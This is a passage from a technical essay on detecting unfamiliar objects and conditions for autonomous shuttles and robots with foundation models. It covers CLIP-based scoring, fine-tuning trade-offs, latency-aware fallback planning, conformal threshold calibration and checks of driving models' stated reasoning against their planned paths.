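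Neither MCM nor negative labels would help here, because the object really does look like a stop sign. The sign doesn't apply to the car because it is part of an advertisement. The reason for using a language model is that it could infer this from a description of the scene and background information about billboards.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) reused these scenes. Its researchers first tried a simpler approach, converting an object detector's description of each scene into a text embedding and comparing it with embeddings from ordinary encounters. This was no more accurate than GPT-4V, a multimodal chat model prompted to reason step by step. The likely reason is that a list such as "stop sign, billboard" omits that the sign is printed on the billboard. The researchers then developed faster embedding-based detectors, since a chat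 model's response time matters on a moving vehicle.

A chat model doesn't always get the relation right either. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives three examples of mistakes by GPT-4o, a later chat model from OpenAI:

- It classified the stop sign on the billboard as normal and described it as an important safety reminder.
- It flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but because the truck was misaligned. It mentioned the light only to note that its colour couldn't be determined.
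- It classified another such truck as normal and didn't mention the light at all.

These failures were selected, so they don't give an error rate. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models may well handle these scenes, but the scenes were published in 2023 and could be in their training data. The billboard answer is still instructive, because everything in it is reasonable except the conclusion. A person is unlikely to call a stop sign in an advertisement a hazard. The sign is a hazard only for a car that will stop for it, and the prompt has to make that clear.

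### Rules and wording

The paper with the GPT-4o examples suggests fine-tuning the model on driving tasks or giving it better examples in the prompt. An engineer could also state a rule: "A sign printed on a billboard, a vehicle or a shop window does not control traffic." Writing this rule takes a minute, while an embedding detector would need new reference images and might still not learn the distinction.

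But the rule could make the model dismiss a real stop sign that stands in front of a billboard. Any change to the prompt can affect scenes the engineer wasn't thinking about, so the team has to treat the new prompt as a new detector and repeat the tests, including those the old prompt passed.

Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can affect detection. Ming and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of five phrasings, such as "a photo of the large" and "a blurry photo of a", each followed by the class name. With their larger CLIP model, this alone reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 38.2% to 35.2%. A set of 80 phrasings did slightly worse than the five. These results are for CLIP, but a chat prompt is much longer and leaves more room for such effects.

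The shuttle team could write ten versions of its prompt with the same meaning and run them all on the same drives. If two versions give different answers on 2% of ordinary images and the model checks one image a second, their answers will differ 72 times an hour. The team would then have to explain why it trusts one version over the other.

A plain verdict of "normal" or "anomaly" also has no threshold to adjust. An engineer can make MCM more or less cautious by changing its threshold, but a verdict gives a single false-alarm rate, which is unlikely to match the one the shuttle needs. The team could ask the model the same question several times and count the answers, though this takes more computing. Some models also provide the probability of each possible answer, which could serve as a score.

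### Invented objects and expected answers

A chat model can describe an object that isn't in the image. Suppose the shuttle's model checks one image a second and invents a hazard in one answer out of 1,000. That is 3.6 false alarms an hour, while the shuttle's requirement allows one unnecessary stop. An invented object can also cause a missed detection. If the model invents a road worker waving traffic past an obstruction, it may judge the scene to be under control.

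Testers can't find these errors from the verdict alone. They need images whose contents people have labelled, so that they can count how many objects the model describes that aren't there. They should do this for ordinary streets as well as hazards.

A related error is to answer from what usually appears together instead of from the image. The beach that CLIP matched with Costa Rica is an example. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the match reflected a strong association between such places and beaches in CLIP's training data more than the photograph itself. A chat model might likewise describe a typical junction instead of the one in the picture. Testers can check for this by editing the traffic light out of a picture of a junction and asking what colour it is. If the answer is "green", it is based on what junctions usually contain. Testers can then compare the error rate on edited pictures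 with the rate on the originals.

### Whether the explanation is true

One of the main attractions of a chat model is that it can explain its verdict in words. An engineer learns little from a strangeness score of 0.91, but can get an idea of what to fix from "a truck ahead is carrying a traffic light". However, the explanation is generated text, and it is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the verdict. The GPT-4o prompt puts the overall classification at the end, so the model at least writes its observations before it decides, but those observations can still omit whatever determined the decision.

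A test that counts only verdicts would record the misaligned truck as a success, because the scene was abnormal and the model flagged it. But the model may have reacted to the misalignment, in which case its explanation is true and the detector missed the traffic light. Or it may have reacted to the traffic light and written a plausible but false explanation.

A single image isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but testers can do so by comparing four simulated images that differ only in whether the truck is straight or misaligned and whether the traffic light is present.

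| Truck | Verdict if the model reacts to misalignment | Verdict if the model reacts to the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, no light | Normal | Normal |
| Straight, with light | Normal | Anomaly |
| Misaligned, no light | Anomaly | Normal |
| Misaligned, with light | Anomaly | Anomaly |

Only the bottom row corresponds to GPT-4o's answer, and it is the same in both columns. The accounts differ in the middle rows. Real results will be less clear-cut, so testers should repeat the comparison with different trucks, streets and lighting, and report how often removing the stated cause changes the verdict. Without such a test, an engineer who reads "vehicle misaligned" in the log might spend a week investigating the truck's position while the shuttle continues to obey traffic lights on the backs of trucks.

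## Choosing between zero-shot use, fine-tuning and a specialised model

Most of the detectors described so far use a foundation model without further training. The shuttle team could also fine-tune the model on its own street images, or train a small specialised network instead. Fine-tuning takes less compute if the team trains only a *linear probe*, a single output layer on top of a frozen encoder.

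Engineers hope for three benefits from reusing a pretrained model. There is good evidence that they will need less data of their own, mixed evidence that one detector can serve many components, and weak evidence that it will handle shifts nobody anticipated.

### Frozen encoders against fine-tuned ones

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this comparison. It splits the classes in each of five image collections into known and unknown ones, which makes the tests near-OOD. In a collection of car photographs, for example, 98 car models were known and 98 unknown. The other collections contain textures, aerial photographs, scenes and everyday objects. The objects appear in six visual styles, such as clip art, so the reference images could also come from five styles and the test images from the sixth. The detectors in this table score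 an image by its distance from the nearest reference image.

| Encoder | AUROC, same style | AUROC, new style |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (pretrained on ImageNet), frozen | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the known classes | 88.6% | 74.8% |

DINOv2's broader pretraining probably helped, though its larger size may have too. In driving scenes, Keser and colleagues likewise found that broad pretraining helped with unfamiliar objects, but not always with fog.

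Fine-tuning added almost nine points when the style stayed the same but only 3.5 in a new style. In the new style, it also worsened FPR95 slightly, from 80.8% to 83.2%. With or without fine-tuning, the detector accepted about four in five unknown images.

AUROC and FPR95 give conflicting results here because of the extremes of the score range. Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the typical known and unknown images further apart. But it also placed unknown classes closer to the known ones than they had been in the original embedding space, and the two groups' scores covered a similar range. The threshold that accepts 95% of known images then accepts more unknown ones too. The shuttle needs an even more extreme threshold to stay within its limit on false alarms, so a gain in AUROC may not help it at all.

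CLIP with class names and the MCM score did best on test images in a new style, with an AUROC of 81.7%. It uses no reference images, so a difference in style between reference and test images doesn't affect it. However, it performed poorly on textures, aerial photographs and car models.

Each fine-tuned detector needed 48 training sessions to complete the benchmark, while the frozen encoders needed none. One encoder can therefore serve many components, such as a traffic-sign reader and a pedestrian detector. But no method of scoring the embeddings was best across the whole benchmark, so each component still needs its own set of known classes, threshold and tests.

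### Why class names fail in an unfamiliar domain

In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings, and a small standard classifier. They initialised the classifier with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned all its layers on the known classes. Each detector treated a low maximum class probability as the sign of an unknown class. The table gives AUROC on near-OOD images, and its last column is COOkeD, which averages the class probabilities from all three models.

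| Known images | Standard classifier | CLIP probe | Zero-shot CLIP | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 83.2% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| Aerial photographs | 94.9% | 96.3% | 72.5% | 94.3% |
| Textures | 71.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet, including altered images | 63.9% | 60.4% | 66.2% | 68.1% |

Each of the three individual approaches has the best result in at least one row. Zero-shot CLIP does worst on aerial photographs and textures, which are unlike most of the captioned pictures it learned from. It classified only 70.1% of the known aerial images correctly, while the probe classified 99.6%. The probe uses the same image encoder, so the embeddings contained the information needed to classify these images, but comparing them with class names missed some of it.

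This weakness would be easy to overlook in a test with far-OOD images, because zero-shot CLIP separated aerial photographs from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 90.6%. On near-OOD aerial images, NegLabel, which adds thousands of unrelated words to the comparison, reached 65.9%, below the 71.9% of plain MCM. A shuttle with ordinary colour cameras is probably less affected than one with thermal cameras, but its team would have to check.

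Trained detectors get worse when their training labels are wrong. When about 40% of the training labels on the small photographs were wrong, the standard classifier's AUROC fell from 83.2% to 71.6% and the probe's from 79.9% to 74.6%. Zero-shot CLIP stayed at 74.0% because it never used the labels. A team that labels its training images automatically therefore has a reason to prefer a frozen encoder.

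### What a few images per class can add

A team with only a few images of each known class can still improve on zero-shot detection. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, kept CLIP's encoders frozen and used 16 images per class. On a varied set of about 100 object classes, zero-shot MCM had an FPR95 of 15.3%. Learning prompt vectors from the 16 images reduced this to 5.0%. Storing the images' embeddings and comparing new images with them, without any training, gave 6.2%, so most of the benefit came from having the examples.

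These results suggest that less data may be needed, but most of the OOD images came from collections that differ clearly from the known classes. The reduction also applies only to training data. Setting the shuttle's threshold still takes tens of thousands of ordinary images, and testing it takes many staged encounters.

### How fine-tuning damages pretrained features

Prompt learning leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, but full fine-tuning alters the encoder. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can reduce accuracy on out-of-distribution images. Training changes the features of images like those in the training set more than it changes the features of other images. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the features of other images.

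A toy example with one feature shows the mechanism. Suppose a pretrained encoder gives a cyclist the feature value 1 in both clear weather and fog, but computes the two values with separate weights. A new output layer multiplies the feature by w, which starts at 0, and the correct output is 1. The team has only images from clear weather.

- If the team trains only w, it rises to 1. The output for the foggy cyclist is then 1 × 1 = 1, which is also correct.
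- If the team trains the encoder too, both change together. With small training steps, w stops at about 0.79 and the clear cyclist's feature at about 1.27, because their product is 1. The foggy cyclist's feature is still 1, so its output is only 0.79.

Kumar and colleagues address this by training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, w would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so no error would remain to change the encoder's pretrained values. Some error remains with real images, but Kumar and colleagues report that this order improves accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

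Fine-tuning doesn't always do harm. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model and found that, on shifted data, linear probes did worst (61%) and full fine-tuning did best (73%). The two findings may be compatible, since Kumar and colleagues expect fine-tuning to fall behind when the shift is large. A shuttle team can't know how large an unanticipated shift will be, so it should keep the frozen model for comparison.

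Another remedy is to average the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

Cappio Borlino and colleagues tested WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, in equal parts (α = 0.5). For DINOv2, it raised AUROC on images in a new style from 74.8% to 78.6% without lowering it in the familiar style. It made smaller ImageNet-trained models considerably worse, so a team considering it would have to test it on its own model.

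### Accuracy under shift and detection of shift

Kumar and colleagues measured how often a network gives the right answer on shifted images. "Out-of-distribution robustness", as in the title of *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), normally refers to this kind of accuracy, which is separate from whether a detector notices an unknown object. The shuttle needs accuracy to recognise a cyclist in light fog and detection to flag a sofa as unknown.

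The toy example shows that fine-tuning can make the output for a foggy cyclist worse while making the fog easier to detect. Before fine-tuning, the clear and foggy cyclists had the same feature, so no detector could have used it to tell them apart. Afterwards, their features were 1.27 and 1, respectively.

In practice, too, the most accurate classifier can be the worst detector. The last row of the COOkeD table reports a test that includes altered images of known classes, such as corrupted photographs and drawings, which the detector should accept. Of the three individual approaches, the CLIP probe classified the most known images correctly (61.9%) but was the worst at separating known classes from unknown ones. Zero-shot CLIP classified 59.2% correctly and was the best detector.

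Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, measured how well lightly tuned CLIP models classify images from unseen styles or sources and how well they detect unknown classes. One method, CRoFT, was meant to improve both. It raised accuracy on unseen styles or sources from 96.1% to 97.3% on one dataset and from 75.1% to 80.2% on another, but its average FPR95 for unknown classes was 56.5%, about twice zero-shot CLIP's 27.2%.

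On ImageNet, a method called GalLoP had the highest accuracy on familiar images, 84.5%, but its AUROC for separating unknown classes from altered images of known ones was only 57.0%, compared with 75.7% for zero-shot CLIP. The two used slightly different scores, which may account for part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues' own method reached 81.9%, so tuning can improve detection when the training objective includes it, but the method still accepted 65.9% of the unknown images at the usual threshold.

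### Sensitivity to meaning and robustness to noise

A detector has to respond to small differences between images to tell a mobility scooter from a motorcycle, but rain, blur and sensor noise also cause small differences. A detector that responds to all of them will stop an autonomous shuttle for raindrops, while one that responds to none will accept the scooter as in-distribution.

Suppose an embedding has one number that tracks meaning and another that tracks appearance. A mobility scooter lies 1 unit from the nearest known class in meaning, while haze moves a familiar cyclist 2 units in appearance. A detector that measures plain distance scores the cyclist as more unusual than the scooter, so any threshold that flags the scooter also flags the cyclist. If training shrinks the appearance number to a quarter of its size, haze moves the cyclist only 0.5 units, and the scooter correctly scores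 as more unusual. But the detector may then also miss dangerously dense fog.

Real embeddings only partly separate meaning from appearance, and training on clean images does little to encourage that separation. In the COOkeD results for ImageNet, adding altered images of known classes lowered AUROC by 16.5 points for the CLIP probe, 13.8 for the standard classifier and 8.9 for zero-shot CLIP. The two trained detectors were slightly better than zero-shot CLIP on clean images but clearly worse on altered ones. Zhu and colleagues found a similar drop for zero-shot CLIP, from 85.8% AUROC with ordinary known images to 75.7% with altered ones.

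A foundation model may well react to unanticipated shifts, but it may react just as strongly to weather the shuttle has to drive in. A team can reduce this problem by including permitted rain and haze in its set of known images, then checking that the detector still distinguishes near-OOD objects in those conditions.

### Uncertainty in a fine-tuned segmentation model

Instead of adding a detector, a team could fine-tune a foundation model for perception and use the model's own uncertainty as the warning. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) tested this in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* with SAM2, a foundation model that outlines objects in images and video. They attached a new decoder, the part that turns features into a class for each pixel, and fine-tuned the network on Cityscapes.

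The network's mIoU was 76.6% in clear weather but 46.7% in heavy artificial rain and 54.0% in dense artificial fog. Broad pretraining evidently didn't keep it accurate in rain or fog. The next table shows how many of the misclassified pixels each method marked as uncertain.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Clear | Rain | Fog | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prediction | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 59 ms |
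| Ten decoders on one encoder | 91.7% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 315 ms |
| Flipped and rescaled copies of the image | 81.3% | 83.9% | 77.4% | 203 ms |
| Ten runs with parts switched off at random | 80.2% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 656 ms |
| An output trained to state its evidence | 51.1% | 75.1% | 67.1% | 73 ms |

These figures make the methods look better than they are. Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so every method marks about half of the pixels as uncertain. Marking pixels at random would score about 50%, so the last method was barely better than chance in clear weather. The threshold also gives a foggy image about as many uncertain pixels as a clear one. The test can therefore show whether a method locates errors within an image, but not whether it would detect that the whole image is unusual.

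Ten decoders gave the best result in clear weather and fog, but they take 315 ms on a data-centre graphics card, which is too slow for a shuttle that checks ten images a second. However, *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) reports that the uncertainty of a model in this family no longer corresponds to its errors on unfamiliar data.

### The cost of sharing one encoder

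The ten decoders share one encoder, so if it loses the information about a dark object on wet asphalt, none of them can recover it. The same limitation applies when a perception network and its monitor share an encoder. Sharing is tempting because the vehicle then has to run only one large model.

Suppose the shuttle encounters strange objects 10,000 times. Perception fails in 100 of these encounters (1%), and the monitor misses 1,000 (10%). If the failures are independent, the monitor misses 10 of the 100 that perception gets wrong, so both fail in 0.1% of all encounters. If shared weaknesses raise the monitor's miss rate among those 100 to 50%, both fail in 50 encounters, or 0.5%.

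The monitor's overall miss rate would not reveal this. It could still be 10% if the monitor missed 950 of the other 9,900 encounters. The correlation between the two kinds of failure would also look harmless. With p as perception's failure rate and q as the monitor's miss rate, it is

(P(both fail) − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)) = (0.005 − 0.001) / 0.030 ≈ 0.13

A correlation of 0.13 between perception failures and monitor misses can make unnoticed failures five times as common as they would be if the two were independent. The useful figure is therefore the share of perception failures that the monitor misses.

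In the runway study, the perception network and its error monitor, which used the network's internal values, got worse together under heavy noise. Unnoticed errors rose from about 16% of images to about 77%. The monitor that checked simple image properties didn't use the network and let no errors through, but only because it rejected every image. The study doesn't isolate the effect of sharing the network's internal values, because the two monitors also measured different things.

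The COOkeD ensemble provides indirect evidence that different models fail on different images. On ImageNet, averaging its three classifiers raised near-OOD AUROC to 82.2%, compared with 77.7% for the best single classifier. If all three had made the same mistakes, averaging would have gained little. But the ensemble combines classifiers, two of which share CLIP's image encoder, so the result does not measure how often a perception network and its monitor fail on the same images.

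A shuttle team can measure its own monitor's miss rate on perception failures. Out of 20 failures, a monitor with a 10% miss rate would miss about two and one with a 50% miss rate about ten, so 20 failures are usually enough to distinguish them. But if perception fails in 1% of encounters, collecting 20 failures takes about 2,000 encounters, most of which the team would have to simulate. Using a separate encoder for the monitor doesn't guarantee that the two models fail independently, since a dirty lens degrades the image both receive. The safety case must therefore support any claim of independence with evidence.

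### A decision procedure

1. List the shifts the detector must flag and those it must tolerate. For fog, blur and darkness, try a monitor of simple image properties first, and consider a foundation model mainly for unfamiliar objects.
2. Check which models the team can open. A closed perception network requires a wrapper. If a supplier provides only a foundation model's embeddings, the team can still use reference images or a probe, but it can't fine-tune the encoder or average weights.
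3. Match the method to the labelled data. With no images, start from class names. With about 16 per class, add stored embeddings or learned prompts. With thousands from varied conditions, try a probe, then fine-tuning, and compare both with a small specialised network. If many labels are wrong, prefer the frozen encoder.
4. Before relying on class names, have the model classify a few hundred labelled crops of known objects. If a probe does far better, the domain is probably unfamiliar to the text side of the model. High accuracy is not enough to pass the detector, as GalLoP's results show.
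5. Time the candidates on the vehicle's own computer. If it can run only one large encoder, share it, measure the monitor's misses among perception's failures, and add a cheap monitor that doesn't use the encoder. If it can run two, give the monitor its own.
6. Compare the remaining candidates at the vehicle's false-alarm limit, using near-OOD objects in the worst weather the ODD permits. Keep the frozen version unless fine-tuning clearly reduces missed detections there.

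A shuttle team with a closed perception network, ordinary colour cameras and a few thousand labelled crops would probably start with a probe on frozen embeddings of individual objects and a separate monitor for fog and darkness. If the probe accepted too many mobility scooters as motorcycles, the team could try fine-tuning and check whether that mistake became less common.

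## Running the detector on a vehicle or robot

A vehicle keeps moving while its detector runs. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 1 metre during a 0.05-second check, but 40 metres if a language model takes 2 seconds to respond. Guo and Su (2026), in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the cycle time of a driving control loop at 20 to 100 milliseconds. They cite a figure of 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for one answer from a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware. A model that slow has to run alongside the control loop or ahead of time.

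### A fast check and a slow decision

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* presents AESOP, a system that continuously runs the text-embedding comparison already described for the billboard scenes. When this fast check flags a scene as unfamiliar, a slower chat model receives the scene description and a list of fallbacks, then either selects a fallback or lets the vehicle continue.

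The researchers timed these steps on a computer designed for small robots, with the GPT models answering over the internet.

| Step | Average time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| List the objects in view | 0.025 s | 0.5 m |
| Embed the list with a small encoder (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.6 m |
| Embed the list with a large encoder (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 6.4 m |
| Update the vehicle's plan | 0.023 s | 0.5 m |
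| Choose a response with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 s | 62 m |
| Choose a response with GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 378 m |

The larger encoder may be worth the extra time. On the simulated scenes with misleading stop signs and traffic lights, its balanced accuracy was 95%, compared with 82% for the small encoder and 90% for GPT-4V. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of ordinary scenes accepted. Both encoders received perfect lists of objects, which a real object detector would not supply.

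A fallback can become impossible while the chat model is still working. Suppose a car at 20 m/s raises an alarm 60 metres before a lay-by, which it can enter at no more than 10 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 50 metres to slow to that speed. If it keeps going at 20 m/s while the model takes 2 seconds to respond, it has only 20 metres left and will miss the lay-by. A car that starts braking at the alarm slows to 14 m/s in those 2 seconds and has 26 metres left, of which it needs only 16 to reach 10 m/s.

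AESOP's planner finds such compromises automatically. It repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Each time, it computes one plan for the normal task and one for each fallback. If the chat model needs at most K time steps to answer, the planner requires

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for k = 0, …, K

where uᵢ(k) is the steering and acceleration at step k of the plan for fallback i. The fallback plans are then identical until the answer arrives, so the vehicle can follow them before it has chosen one. Until there is an alarm, the normal plan has to share only its first step with the fallback plans, which lets the vehicle work at close to its usual speed.

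The researchers prove that if such plans exist at the start, at least one fallback always stays reachable, and the vehicle reaches the chosen one within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the vehicle moves as its model predicts and that the chat model's answer arrives within K steps. It doesn't cover whether the fast check catches the hazard or whether the chat model chooses well.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the fallback that the chat model chose. A planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, about half the average for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the table. The 100% success rate therefore depends on the chat model answering within the time limit, and engineers should set that limit from its slowest answers,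 not its average. The researchers do not specify what the vehicle should do if the limit expires. The obvious choice is a fallback that engineers selected in advance.

They also flew a real drone whose task was to land on a red box. It diverted when another drone was already there. When an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard on the ground set off an alarm, the drone still landed normally.

Having a chat model review a fast detector's alarms can help, but the chat model can also dismiss real hazards. On text descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning dismissed 90% of harmless anomalies and 11% of dangerous ones. If the fast detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes and the chat model confirms 89% of those, the vehicle responds to about 85% of all dangerous scenes.

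The fast check also needs a low false-alarm rate. AESOP's threshold accepts 95% of ordinary scenes. At that setting, the shuttle had a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. If those alarms were independent, a vehicle that deliberates for 2 seconds after each one would spend about half its journey waiting for answers.

### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

People chose AESOP's fallback sites in advance, and its planner doesn't check whether anything dangerous is there now. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, which does most of its slow reasoning before any alarm.

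During normal operation, FORTRESS looks for places the robot could go. An engineer writes a general strategy, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and a vision-language model points to matching places in the camera image. FORTRESS uses depth measurements to convert these points into coordinates, which the robot stores. The search takes 5.8 seconds.

A chat model also lists about ten kinds of danger for the setting, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes between 4 and 16 seconds depending on the model. A text encoder turns each danger φ into an embedding e_φ. After an alarm, the system embeds a description of the objects near each point on a possible route and computes

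d = 1 − cos(e, e_φ)

where e is the embedding of the description. The point counts as unsafe if d is below a threshold Δ_φ, which the system sets so that most descriptions from past safe operation lie further away. This method can accept a ladder and a person separately but reject a person standing on a ladder, even if the robot has no record of such an accident.

Each safety check takes 0.011 seconds, and planning a route takes another 1.28 seconds on average. A hovering drone can wait that long, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 26 metres. The shuttle's stopping calculation allowed only 0.3 seconds between the alarm and the brakes, so the shuttle would have to start braking before it had a route.

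Ganai and colleagues compared the embedding check with asking a reasoning model at runtime whether each scene was safe. The boat and road-vehicle scenes were synthetic text descriptions, while the walking robot's scenes came from a real room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI encoder | 97% | 89% | 73% |
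| FORTRESS with Qwen2 encoder | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI encoder | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |

The best encoder in each setting beat o3-mini, but the best one was different each time. A team that picked the Voyage AI encoder because of its result on boats would have done worse than o3-mini on the walking robot. However, o3-mini took 3.2 seconds per answer, so the embedding check may be the only practical option during an emergency.

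In a simulated city, a drone using FORTRESS landed safely on a roof in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, unsafe objects occupied every roof. A planner based on AESOP flew close to people at a rooftop party because it avoided only collisions. Another planner kept 4 metres away from every detected object and often found no route.

Stored fallbacks can also go out of date. A car at 20 m/s travels 116 metres during the 5.8-second search, so by the end of the search the car may have passed the lay-by it found, or the lay-by may be occupied. In the simulation, FORTRESS kept checking for objects during the flight and switched to another site when necessary. Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work.

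Slow models are better suited to conditions that change slowly. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to classify the road surface, weather and lighting every 2 seconds. A controller that runs 20 times a second then adjusts its limits on acceleration, steering and following distance. These limits matter because a car at 20 m/s needs about 25 metres to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but about 100 metres at 0.2. The system completed all its trials in the CARLA driving simulator. However, the model has to label every surface dry, wet or snowy, so it has no correct label for ice or oil, and a wrong label could make the controller assume far too much grip.

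### Conformal calibration of the threshold

*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate. To limit false alarms to a share α, the team computes strangeness scores for n ordinary examples, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 5%, k is 95. A new ordinary example is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the combined scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

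The same method can limit missed detections if the team has dangerous examples. The team computes a danger score for each of 99 such examples and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest score. A new dangerous example then scores below the threshold at most 10% of the time.

The method limits false alarms with any score, but with a poor score it will miss many out-of-distribution inputs. A strict limit also requires many calibration examples. The shuttle's limit of about one false alarm in 2,900 checks requires at least 2,899, because with fewer there is no position k to use.

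The guarantee is an average over all dangerous encounters. If 80% of them happen by day and the monitor catches all of those, it can miss half of the encounters at night and still catch 90% overall.

It also assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. Video breaks this assumption because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If all 99 examples came from the same ten seconds of driving, they would provide little more information than a single example.

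A change of location also breaks it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* tests this with CLIP image embeddings and a threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary scores, which is nearly the same calculation. The false-alarm rate was 5% when the reference images included the test routes, but 57% when they came only from other routes, because CLIP's embeddings also reflected harmless differences in appearance.

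Exchangeability is even harder to justify for unknown objects. A team can sample ordinary driving inside its ODD, but it can't draw a representative sample of hazards nobody has thought of. Conformal calibration can therefore support a limit on false alarms much better than one on missed unknown objects.

### A calibrated monitor in simulation

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Marques, Fang and colleagues tried to limit missed detections to 10%. They drew a car's planned path on its camera image and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in the CARLA simulator caused a collision.

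Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, the two models Marques and colleagues tested, were poor at judging danger without calibration. The researchers trained a linear probe on each model's internal activations to produce a better danger score. They then calibrated that score separately on safe and unsafe examples, giving more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. They tested the method on 15,321 frames from scenarios not used in training or calibration.

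| Monitor | Unsafe frames caught, Qwen | False alarms, Qwen | Unsafe frames caught, Cosmos | False alarms, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Calibrated, same threshold for every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Calibrated, threshold adapted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method caught a larger share of the unsafe frames than the models' own answers did, by 85.0 percentage points for Qwen and 49.3 for Cosmos. But it raised an alarm on about half of the safe frames. With Qwen, about three in four alarms were false, even though 16% of the test frames were unsafe, far more than on an ordinary road. The 51.8% false-alarm rate is about 1,500 times what the shuttle can tolerate per check.

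The middle row suggests that exchangeability failed. That method has the same 90% guarantee if exchangeability holds, but it caught only about 80% of unsafe frames. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that frames from the same drive are correlated, which breaks exchangeability, and that the change of scenarios also affected the results. The full method came close to 90% in these tests, but the theorem can't guarantee the same result elsewhere. The results also depended on how the researchers measured similarity between scenes.

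### When the controller is itself a foundation model

Some robots and cars use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In-distribution is hard to define for such a controller. For example, a request to fold an unfamiliar kind of shirt may be OOD relative to the robot's training tasks, even though shirts of that kind appear in the pretraining images. These models are also used specifically to handle new requests, so a detector that raised an alarm at every new task would defeat their purpose.

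*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts failure instead of novelty. It reads the controller's internal features and outputs a number for how likely the robot is to fail its current task. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts and tested it on other tasks, with several controllers, in simulation and on real robots. They report that signs of failure are similar enough across tasks for the monitor to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. They use conformal prediction to balance accuracy against how early the alarm comes.

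The method needs recorded failures, which can be collected with little harm when a robot arm drops a cup but not when a car hits someone. The monitor also relies on the controller's features, so it will probably miss any hazard those features don't register.

Some driving models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can also check. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. If the explanation is "change lane to the left" but the planned path stays in the current lane, something has gone wrong.

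This check is useful only if the explanation is right. People judged 150 explanations and found a third unreliable, mostly because the explanations described something the camera images didn't support. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was actually in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

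The researchers then had language models judge whether the explanation and the path agreed. At first the judges received the path only as coordinates, and they often mistook a path that followed a bend for a lane change. Every judge did better when also given the path's position relative to the lane.

| Judge, with lane information | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False positives (of 74) | Typical time |
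|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
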